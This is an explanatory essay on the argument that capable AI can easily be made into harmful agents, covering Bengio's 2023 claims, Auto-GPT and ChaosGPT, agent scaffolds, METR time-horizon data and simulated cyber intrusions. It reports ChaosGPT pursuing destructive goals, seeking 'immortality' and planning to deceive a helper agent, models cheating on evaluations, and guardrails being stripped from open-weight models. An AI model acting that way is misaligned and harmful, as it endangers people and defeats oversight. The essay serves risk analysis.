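# The argument that capable AI will be easy to turn into harmful agents and hard to keep from people who want them

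## What was claimed in 2023, step by step

In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could act in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humans. Researchers had worried for two decades about how such a system might arise by mistake, when a machine pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. Bengio drew attention to a more direct route, in which somebody deliberately builds the system and tells it to kill. He made the case in a May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, and again in June in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-winner with Bengio of the 2018 Turing Award, made related remarks that spring, as did researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

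### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help or consent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, kept the weights of its 2023 models on its own computers and sold access through accounts. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and its provider can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

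An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions in several steps, without a person approving each one. A language model alone only returns some text and stops. To make an agent, a programmer adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model a goal, carries out whatever action the model's text names (such as searching the web, saving a file or running code), returns the result and asks for the next action. Bengio calls the scaffold a "wrapper".

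Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend and to respect their interests. The term leaves open which people, and much of what follows depends on the answer. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, together with the filters, monitoring and account checks that a provider puts around it. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer such requests despite its safeguards.

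### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, on 14 March 2023. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published Auto-GPT, a free scaffold for OpenAI's models. The user typed in a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals in plain English. The program had the model break the goals into smaller tasks and work through them, using a web browser and a store of files. Normally the user approved each action. According to the notes for Auto-GPT on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the user could also approve a batch of actions at once or start the program in a "continuous" mode. Continuous mode required no approvals, and the project's documentation advised against using it.

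On 5 April, six days after the launch, a user posted a video of a modified Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT running in continuous mode. Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and ruin, control people by manipulating them, and "attain immortality". Each goal came with a short explanation. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* reproduces the one for immortality, which covered the system's continued existence, replication and evolution.

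Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT then mostly searched the web. It looked up the most destructive weapons, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and tweeted about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent, running on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 model, to research weapons further. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive the second agent into ignoring its instructions, but the plan failed and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* adds that the agent planned to stay within the law while manipulating the public.

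When Vice reported on ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. People later watched it for the spectacle, and Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT* counted more than 119,000 views of the video within a week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the failure to a lack of both intelligence and means, and noted that agents of this kind planned badly and repeated their mistakes.

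Accounts differ on which model was running. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, reached through OpenAI's official API, which lets other programs use its models. But *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) dates the episode from the release of GPT-4 and says the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which suggests that the model was GPT-4. Futurism also mentions GPT-4, but only when quoting the Auto-GPT project's slogan. The creator's description of the video, as reported by Know Your Meme, mentions a modified Auto-GPT and the official API but doesn't name a model. Auto-GPT could run on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, since its notes on PyPI include an option called "gpt3only". GPT-3.5 is the better-supported answer, though not certain, because only The Decoder names the model explicitly and no other account directly contradicts it.

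The claim that filters were bypassed has less support. In Vice's account, the main agent simply complied with the goals, and only the helper agent refused and kept refusing. The Decoder and the video's description agree that ChaosGPT ran on a hosted model used in the ordinary way, which matters more for the argument about access.

### Bengio's definitions, hypotheses and claims

Bengio published his post the following month and thanked Hinton, among others, for comments on the draft. The post is structured like a short proof, with definitions, hypotheses and claims, and in several places it includes a counter-argument and a rebuttal.

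Bengio first defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in a catastrophically harmful way, whether or not it ever does. He then defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and tries to achieve its own goals, including subgoals of a goal that a human supplied. This definition is broad because any system that has to work out how to reach an assigned goal will form subgoals. A person can therefore create autonomy in this sense just by giving a capable system a difficult task. Bengio regards an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce as fully autonomous, and as the most dangerous case.

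The technical part of the argument rests on two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Bengio reports that scientists generally agree on this, and says that anyone who rejects it would have to believe either in some supernatural ingredient or that intelligence depends on the material it runs on. Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because computers have advantages that brains lack. An AI system can copy itself onto many machines and pool what all the copies learn. It can also take in the contents of the internet quickly, whereas a human brain has a large capacity but narrow channels for input and output. Bengio acknowledges that evolution gave brains useful built-in tendencies that AI systems did not yet have. But evolution also had to work within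 about 12 watts per brain, while the clusters that train large models draw roughly a million watts.

From these he derives three claims.

1. Given the two hypotheses, people could build an autonomous, goal-directed, superintelligent AI. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, already produces systems that pursue goals, so superintelligence is the only missing part.
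2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles for building superintelligence.

Claim 2 is close to true by definition, as Bengio says. A system that is smarter than everyone and whose goals do not guarantee restraint could do catastrophic harm, and the label requires only that possibility. Bengio grants that the harm may not happen and that researchers may learn to align such systems well. But he answers that they have not yet learned how, and that the gap in power between the system and its makers could amplify even a slight misalignment.

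Claim 3 is conditional on the discovery of the principles, and it doesn't state when or whether anyone will discover them. A few lines later, however, Bengio writes that knowing the recipe for a rogue AI is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3", which is more than the claim supports. Hypothesis 1 makes the recipe possible in principle, but the timing requires a forecast. Bengio gives one only in the FAQ, where his 95 percent confidence interval for superhuman AI is 5 to 20 years.

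In the most relevant section, "Genocidal Humans", Bengio writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for a person with the right skills and means to build one with the explicit objective of destroying all or part of humanity. He lists anger, hatred and mental illness among the sources of such a wish. People with this wish have so far not killed on a catastrophic scale because they are few and individuals generally lack the means. A public recipe for rogue AI would give them the means, especially if many people could get the code and hardware. He contrasts this with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise to make and destroys one city or region at a time.

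Bengio does not separate two kinds of people in this passage. A builder makes a rogue AI from a recipe, which takes engineering skill and a great deal of hardware. A borrower only needs to write instructions for a model that somebody else has already trained. Bengio is describing borrowers when he predicts that any hacker will be able to put their own "pre-prompt", meaning general instructions in ordinary language, on top of an open-source model. He is also thinking of them when he recalls how quickly people jailbroke ChatGPT. Far more people could borrow a model than build one, because borrowing takes much less skill and hardware. Safeguards and control over weights would stop a borrower, but a builder would have to be cut off from hardware and know-how.

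The rest of the post concerns harm that nobody intends. A system may adopt a dangerous subgoal on the way to a harmless goal. It may seize control of its own reward signal and then protect that control above everything else. Competition among companies and armies may favour ever more autonomous systems. Bengio calls this category broader and less well understood than deliberate misuse, which he presents as the simplest scenario to grasp. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the post for general readers, listed malicious humans as one of four reasons why an AI's goals might conflict with humanity's.

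### The wrapper, the bad actors and a question of filing

The argument took its characteristic form in Bengio's FAQ of June 2023. He was then recommending AI systems that would only answer questions, with no goals, no ability to act and no interest in preserving themselves. He called them oracles and was quite confident that researchers could make them both superhuman and safe. In the same answer he conceded that "conceptually it would not be difficult to write a wrapper" that would turn an oracle into an autonomous agent. The wrapper would query the oracle about how to reach some goal and then act on the replies. He observed that Auto-GPT had done exactly this with ChatGPT, and that the result was harmless only because ChatGPT was not smarter than people.

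This concession counts against Bengio's own preferred design. If the oracle is safe only as long as nobody turns it into an agent, its safety depends on who has access to it and what they want. Bengio drew that conclusion himself, writing that a recipe for safe AI would not be enough without political and social arrangements to keep people from ignoring it.

Hinton's remarks are better known than Bengio's argument but provide less support for the claim. On leaving Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how one could "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". The line has often been used since to summarize the danger from malicious use, but according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, one of his main concerns in the interview was that fake text and images would leave the public unable to tell what was true. He came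 closer to Bengio's argument at a conference two days after the interview appeared, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton said there that people have to solve alignment in a world with bad actors "who want to build robot soldiers that kill people". He also expected that someone would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and that the systems would then seek control over their surroundings because it is useful for almost anything, even though nobody had intended this. Hinton offered no argument that safeguards must fail or that access is uncontrollable, so his remarks add expert judgment rather than further argument.

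Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, treated the subject more systematically in June. They sort catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the systems). They cover deliberate release under malicious use, in section 2.2, "Unleashing AI Agents", where they write that "malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs". They give ChaosGPT as an example and warn about what more advanced versions might do. The chapter called "Rogue AIs" deals with loss of control over systems whose own goals go wrong, so someone who reads only that chapter will miss the cases where a person supplies the harmful goal.

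In Section 2.2, the three also argue that releasing a sufficiently capable agent with no one in control of it could cause mass destruction, even if nobody told it to harm anyone. The people to worry about might therefore include enthusiasts for faster technological progress and people who believe that AIs deserve freedom.

Later documents also cover deliberate release, though they classify it in different ways. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (October 2023), by Bengio, Hinton and a large group of colleagues, describes malicious actors deliberately embedding undesirable goals in autonomous systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides loss-of-control scenarios by whether the AI actively undermines human control and, if so, whether somebody designed or instructed it to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also by Bengio and colleagues, lists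 intentional malicious use as a cause of irreversible loss of control, along with technical failure and corner cutting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still lists deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems as a way control could be lost.

### The argument in six steps

Put together, these pieces make a chain.

1. Very capable AI exists.
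2. People can easily turn it into an agent.
3. The agent will take on a harmful goal if somebody gives it one.
4. Somebody wants to give it one.
5. Nobody can deny access to all such people.
6. The defences that remain fail to stop the agent.

Bengio gives these steps very unequal support. He argues at length for the existence of very capable AI, and his two hypotheses serve only that argument. To show that agents are easy to make, he offers the wrapper remark and a working example, Auto-GPT. It turned a chat model into something that pursued goals, and within a week of its launch a member of the public had given it an appalling one. But Auto-GPT showed only that such agents were easy to assemble, not that they were competent.

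Bengio argues that an agent will accept a harmful goal. He says that people can state goals in natural language, which makes it "easy for almost anyone to dictate a nefarious goal", and that jailbreaks of ChatGPT had shown that trained-in restraint was weak. In the FAQ he considers the objection that intelligence and goals might be inseparable, so that no one could give a murderous goal to a system built to be harmless. He replies that researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, and that humans are also very good at taking on new goals. This counters the claim that such a change is impossible, but it does not establish that an outsider could easily make one in a model with good safeguards. The ChatGPT of early 2023 is a poor guide to how easy that would be.

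He cites the many genocides in history and the sources of violence in any society as evidence that willing people exist. He does not estimate how many people want *everyone* dead, and most of those who start wars or commit genocide have wanted something else.

The argument is weakest on access. The May post's crucial claim is only that any hacker will be able to instruct a powerful model if hardware keeps getting cheaper and open-source developers keep their leading role. The FAQ adds that nuclear material is hard to get and tightly controlled, while anyone can download software or use an API, generally without a licence. These points describe what happens when nobody intervenes, but they don't show that intervention would fail. Bengio cannot really believe that it must fail, since he recommends restricting access to the most capable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a better reason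 for pessimism. Where many developers could release a dangerous model, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone, even if that developer means well.

Bengio mostly assumes that the defences fail. The May post barely discusses them. In the FAQ, he observes that society built its protections against human criminals and that nobody knows how well they would work against something smarter. He also concedes that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, and that groups working in secret would probably have less money and fewer top scientists. He worries most about a sudden algorithmic advance that puts one system far ahead of all the others. If AI improves without such a jump, his own answers leave the sixth step in some doubt.

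### Could be built, will be built, will succeed

Much of the confusion about the 2023 argument comes from sliding between three statements of very different strength.

Claim 3 is that somebody *could* build a rogue AI, and Bengio says explicitly that he is claiming no more than this at that point. The claim depends only on the technical steps. A person may accept it without being very worried, just as most people don't worry much about the many terrible things that are possible but do not happen.

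The claim that somebody *will* build a harmful agent also requires willing people and open access. The Center for AI Safety argued from the example of ChaosGPT that once AIs can cause severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask". This reasoning depends on large numbers, as some invented figures show. Suppose a million people have access to a sufficiently capable system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it for mass killing. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With a thousand people, it is about 0.1 percent. An attempt can therefore be likely even if very few people would make one, provided that enough people have access, and narrowing access lowers the chance almost in proportion.

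It takes only one person to ask an agent to cause a catastrophe, but the appeal to numbers does not settle whether the attempt will succeed. That depends on how capable the agent is and on what everyone else is doing with their own AI systems at the time. A failed attempt may also put defenders on their guard.

ChaosGPT helps separate these claims. It is evidence that someone will issue the instruction almost as soon as the tool exists, even if Bengio describes the episode as a joke "for now", and that a hosted model in April 2023 let the instruction through. It is not evidence about whether a capable agent could get past the world's defences, because nothing ChaosGPT did required a defence.

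### Why the intent route would survive a solution to alignment

There are, then, two ways to arrive at a rogue AI. On the *intent route* a person deliberately gives an agent a harmful goal. On the *misalignment route* the system pursues a harmful goal or subgoal that nobody intended. Bengio keeps them apart in a poll at the head of his FAQ, which asks readers how likely it is that someone will intentionally instruct a superhuman AI to do something catastrophic and, separately, how likely it is that someone's instructions will leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. (The poll feeds a formula for the overall risk.)

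Most technical research on AI safety aims at the misalignment route, but success there would not close the other route. If an aligned system is one that does what its operator intends, then a destructive operator gets a destructive agent, and a more dependable one than before. An agent that misreads its instructions or pursues its own subgoals is less useful to a would-be mass murderer, as it is to anyone else, and alignment in this sense corrects those faults.

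Suppose instead that an aligned system refuses to take part in mass harm, whoever asks. This is much better, but it protects people only from the systems that refuse. A destructive actor would try to get one that doesn't, perhaps by altering downloaded weights or training a model without the restraint. Or the actor could put a scaffold around an oracle, which has no goals of its own to align. In the summary of his May post, Bengio writes more generally that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is not clear how they would prevent others from building rogue AI.

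Solving alignment would still help indirectly against deliberate misuse. Bengio expects that using AI to defend against rogue or misused AI would probably require safe and aligned systems. A world with such systems would be better placed at the sixth step, even if the first five were unchanged.

The two routes also overlap more than their definitions suggest. As Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a person may release an agent on purpose without wishing anybody harm, and the harm then comes from goals that the system forms by itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that some operators may want to deploy self-preserving AI. Self-preservation is the subgoal that theorists of misalignment most fear a system will develop on its own, since a system can achieve very little once it is switched off. The maker of ChaosGPT gave it this goal deliberately, listing "attain immortality"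 as the fifth of its goals.

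## How much work it takes to turn a model into an agent

Auto-GPT was a simple program, and agents in 2026 still work in much the same way. Following one through a harmless task shows how little the scaffold has to do.

### The loop

Suppose a choir secretary has a folder of 60 sign-up forms and wants a table of names and voice parts. The secretary types this request into a scaffold, which sends it to the model with a list of available actions: list a folder, read a file, run a program, write a file, or finish. The model returns a line of text naming one action, in this case listing the folder. The scaffold parses the line, runs the command and adds the 60 file names to the text. It then sends the whole text back to the model to get the next action.

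The model reads the first form, then the second. The fourteenth is a photograph, and the read command returns nothing. A good model then calls a text-recognition program, whereas a poor one tries to read the same file again. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold periodically has the model write notes (forms 1 to 30 done, form 14 needs checking) and continues from them. After writing the table, the model may count the rows, get 59, and go back for the missing singer. The loop stops when the model selects "finish", when it reaches a limit on steps or spending, or when the secretary interrupts it.

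The model's only job here is to say what should be done next, given the goal and everything that has happened so far. The goal is a sentence in the text, the text itself serves as the memory, and a line of code provides persistence by repeating the request. So a model that has no goals of its own and retains nothing between replies can still run an agent, as long as its answers are good. This is why Bengio's oracle could become an agent without any change to the oracle.

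### Tools and agents, 2012 to 2019

In 2012, long before language models could act as agents, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent. He suggested that it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to a driver who is free to ignore it. He described the tool and the agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool then presents the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action.

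Karnofsky meant this as reassurance that developers had a safer option, which was also closer to how people ordinarily write software. But his sketch also shows how little separates the two systems, because everything difficult is in the first instruction, which they share.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that developers would turn tools into agents. Requiring a person to approve each step slows a system down, so anyone with competitors has a reason to drop the requirement. Gwern also argued that a system able to choose what to compute, look up or try next will learn and solve problems better than one that only responds. This second point supports Bengio's argument in one respect, because it implies that developers will do the conversion themselves. But it also weakens the argument, because it implies that wrapping a model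 that only answers questions gives a worse agent than training a model to act.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Turning AI into an agent would then take more work, because someone would have to combine a planning service, a design service and many others into one system with one goal. Drexler thought this was possible, but he argued that a world well supplied with such services could protect itself from a hostile agent. That claim is about the sixth step of Bengio's argument rather than the second.

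The language models of the 2020s fit Drexler's picture poorly. A single model can plan and can write code and letters, so a scaffold built on it has all of these abilities. Gwern's forecast about incentives has held up better, since the leading companies now train and sell their models as agents.

### Why the agents of 2023 stalled

The loop is simple, but ChaosGPT and similar agents achieved nothing, in large part because the chance of failure grows with each step a task requires. If a task takes *n* steps in a row, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. An agent that is 95 percent reliable at each step completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time, and one that is 99 percent reliable completes it 82 percent of the time. Over 100 steps, those chances fall to 0.6 percent and 37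 percent.

A model that is right 95 percent of the time is impressive in conversation, where the user can ignore a bad reply. As an agent, it has only an even chance of completing about 13 steps without an error. At 99 percent reliability, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows tasks roughly ten times as long, so improvements that users hardly notice in conversation can make a great difference to an agent.

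Many mistakes can be undone, which raises the chance of success above what the formula gives. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the effective reliability of each step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An agent that starts at 95 percent and repairs four errors in five reaches 99 percent, so its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 percent even though it makes errors at the same rate. The agents of 2023 repaired few of their errors, partly because GPT-3.5 could take in only about 3,000 words at a time and soon lost track of what it had already tried.

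Measurements also support this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared models released since 2019 and found that they could finish increasingly long tasks. METR attributed this mainly to the models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

### Shorter scaffolds, better models

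The SWE-agent developers recall in a post about their coding agents that early models were good at chatting and not much else, so programmers needed creative and complicated scaffolds to get useful work out of them. By 2025, companies were training models specifically for agentic coding. The developers wondered how simple a scaffold could now be, and wrote one in about 100 lines of Python.

Mini-SWE-agent is a hundred-line scaffold that was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to write a fix for each problem, and automatic tests then check the fix. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65 percent of the problems in July 2025, according to the SWE-bench site. Anthropic had reported 70 percent for the same model, using a scaffold it never published. The hundred lines cover only the agent itself. The connection to the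 model, the working environment and the script that starts everything require a bit more code, according to the SWE-agent project's notes for users.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated on 1 September 2026, shows how much scores rose as models improved while the scaffold stayed minimal. Almost every model ran in mini-SWE-agent with a single tool, a command line. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0 percent of the problems, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 96.4 percent at an average cost of ten cents each. Command A, at the bottom of the list, solved 7.8 percent with the same scaffold. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because the scores can hardly go any higher.

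The leaderboard also includes a few commercial scaffolds, and they do no better. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent, the short scaffold, and 76.4 percent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because the mini-SWE-agent runs cost two to three times as much, and the extra computation may account for the difference. Still, if sophisticated scaffolding were essential, the commercial products should have been well ahead.

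These are also fairly small tasks. A person would need less than an hour each for 455 of the 500. Models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, since the projects are public. The scores show that a very short scaffold is enough for short technical jobs, but showing the same for longer jobs would take other evidence.

Someone who wants an agent doesn't have to write even a hundred lines of code, because free agents are available. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under an earlier name, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through an ordinary messaging app. It keeps notes in text files and can start work at set intervals without waiting for a message. Hermes Agent, which the American company Nous Research released in 2026, also saves procedures that have worked so that it can reuse them. Both have the same basic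 design as Auto-GPT, but with better memory and far better models. The user can choose the model, including one that runs on the user's own hardware.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's standard measure is the 50 percent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

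Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects METR's figures for recent models, including the horizon for 80 percent success.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
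| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The corresponding figure for early 2024 was about four minutes. METR's fit puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days.

In the last two columns of the table, the 80 percent horizon is between a quarter and a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. It would be about a third if errors struck at a constant rate, as in the simple formula above, so something besides accumulated slips must also cause failures. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, provide a clue. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So an agent's failures come partly from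 particular things it cannot do, and trying again doesn't help with those. An attack that has many different parts could fail because the agent cannot do one of them.

The newest figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, and METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable. Agents also sometimes cheat, getting the score without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Metavert reports that Sol's result is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

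Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This makes some of the early growth look more dramatic than it was, but it doesn't inflate the recent growth.

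*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised test that METR published on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

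Models did worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

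Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on work inside AI companies. Some forecasters estimate a model's METR horizon from its score on a general index of capability. Naam finds that, at 80 percent success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap must come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. But METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones.

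Bengio's second step therefore depends on what the agent has to do. Agents remain weak at plots that last months, involve human accomplices and offer no way to tell whether they are on track. Breaking into a computer network is different because the attacker finds out almost at once whether each move has worked.

### Simulated break-ins

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks built for practising attacks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) summarise its results up to spring 2026. In 2023, AI systems could barely do apprentice-level tasks. By April 2026, they completed nearly all of those and up to 73 percent of expert tasks, which used to require about ten years' experience. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could also carry out a simulated 32-step intrusion from start to finish without help.

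According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed the hack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. By the formula for compounding error, that improvement corresponds to raising the reliability of each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent, though the calculation is only illustrative because each of the 32 steps involves many separate actions. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved.

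The institute cautioned that the 32-step network was small and weakly defended. It then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the speed of progress surprised the institute.

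The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right condition for judging the second step on its own. The results therefore describe what an agent could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less. These agents found their own way through a long task in a defended setting, which is much harder than posting two tweets about a Soviet bomb.

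### If the difficulty lies in the model

A sceptic may object that none of this shows that agents are easy to make. A scaffold is easy to write only because a company has already spent enormous sums on a model that can work out what to do next. Mini-SWE-agent is almost useless when it runs on Command A, and a destructive actor who put a scaffold around a weak model would get an agent as ineffective as ChaosGPT.

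The objection is correct about where the difficulty lies, and Vals AI's leaderboard is good evidence for it. But it isn't very reassuring, because the developer does the difficult part once and nobody else who uses the model has to repeat it. Developers now also do most of the work of turning models into agents, since they train models to use tools and persist through long tasks because customers want that. The second step of Bengio's argument has therefore largely merged with the first. Once a very capable general model exists, a capable agent either exists too or can be built in an afternoon.

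Restricting scaffolds would therefore achieve almost nothing, because they are short, free and widely copied, and any model that scores well on coding benchmarks could write one. Any protection has to come from the model's behaviour, control over who can use the model, or defences in the outside world.

Turning a model into an agent still takes some work. METR tries several scaffolds for each new model and adjusts them on a small set of practice tasks before it measures anything, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. An unskilled user would presumably get less out of the same model, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much less.

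A scaffold can also act only through a computer, so it can't handle materials in a laboratory or walk into a building. In his FAQ, Bengio replies that an agent could manipulate or pay people to act for it, and that organised crime would probably do well-paid work without knowing that the client was an AI. This is plausible for errands, but he offers no evidence that it would work for a long and delicate project, where hired strangers make mistakes and may go to the police.

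### Scientist AI and the wrapper

In his later research, Bengio tries to build AI that has intelligence without agency. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he compares today's language models to actors, because they are trained first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. A job candidate who tells an interviewer "I agree with you" may be lying, so the training data would record only that the candidate said it, which is true. The system would look for the hypotheses that best explain such records, give each a probability, and use them to answer questions. It would have no goals and contain no hidden agent. In 2023 he called such a tool an open research problem, and in the talk he concedes that it is still not obvious anyone can build one.

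Yoshua Bengio proposes to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail. An ordinary agent suggests an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would hurt people, and the software blocks it if that probability is too high. Estimating the probability requires a good understanding of the world but no goals.

But the same predictions can also be used to build an agent. Someone with a goal could have an ordinary language model suggest 50 possible actions, then ask the predictor how likely the goal would be if each action were taken next. A scaffold would carry out the action with the highest probability, report the result and start again. Twenty rounds would take 1,000 questions to the predictor. The predictor would still have no goals and would answer every question honestly, but the whole system would be an agent in Bengio's sense. The predictor's honesty would even make it more useful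 for this, because the operator could rely on its answers.

Bengio accepts much of this. He suggests that non-agentic systems could serve as building blocks for safe agents, and he says that very intelligent machines could still be dangerous "in the wrong hands" even if people never lost control of them. He also points out that anyone running an open-weight model can remove the code that imposes safety conditions. They could remove a guardrail in the surrounding software in the same way. Scientist AI therefore mainly addresses misalignment. It also adds a better filter against deliberate misuse, but the filter works only while whoever controls the system wants to keep it.

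Some narrow systems can't be turned into harmful agents by adding a wrapper. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, cannot plan a burglary. A general predictor could refuse to estimate the effects of actions, but then it would be useless as a guardrail and of little use to scientists, who need to know what an experiment is likely to reveal before they run it. A provider could watch for accounts that send long runs of suspicious questions, but that safeguard depends on how the system is hosted, not on its design. As long as a system accurately predicts what actions will lead to, people can use its predictions to choose their actions, however it works internally.

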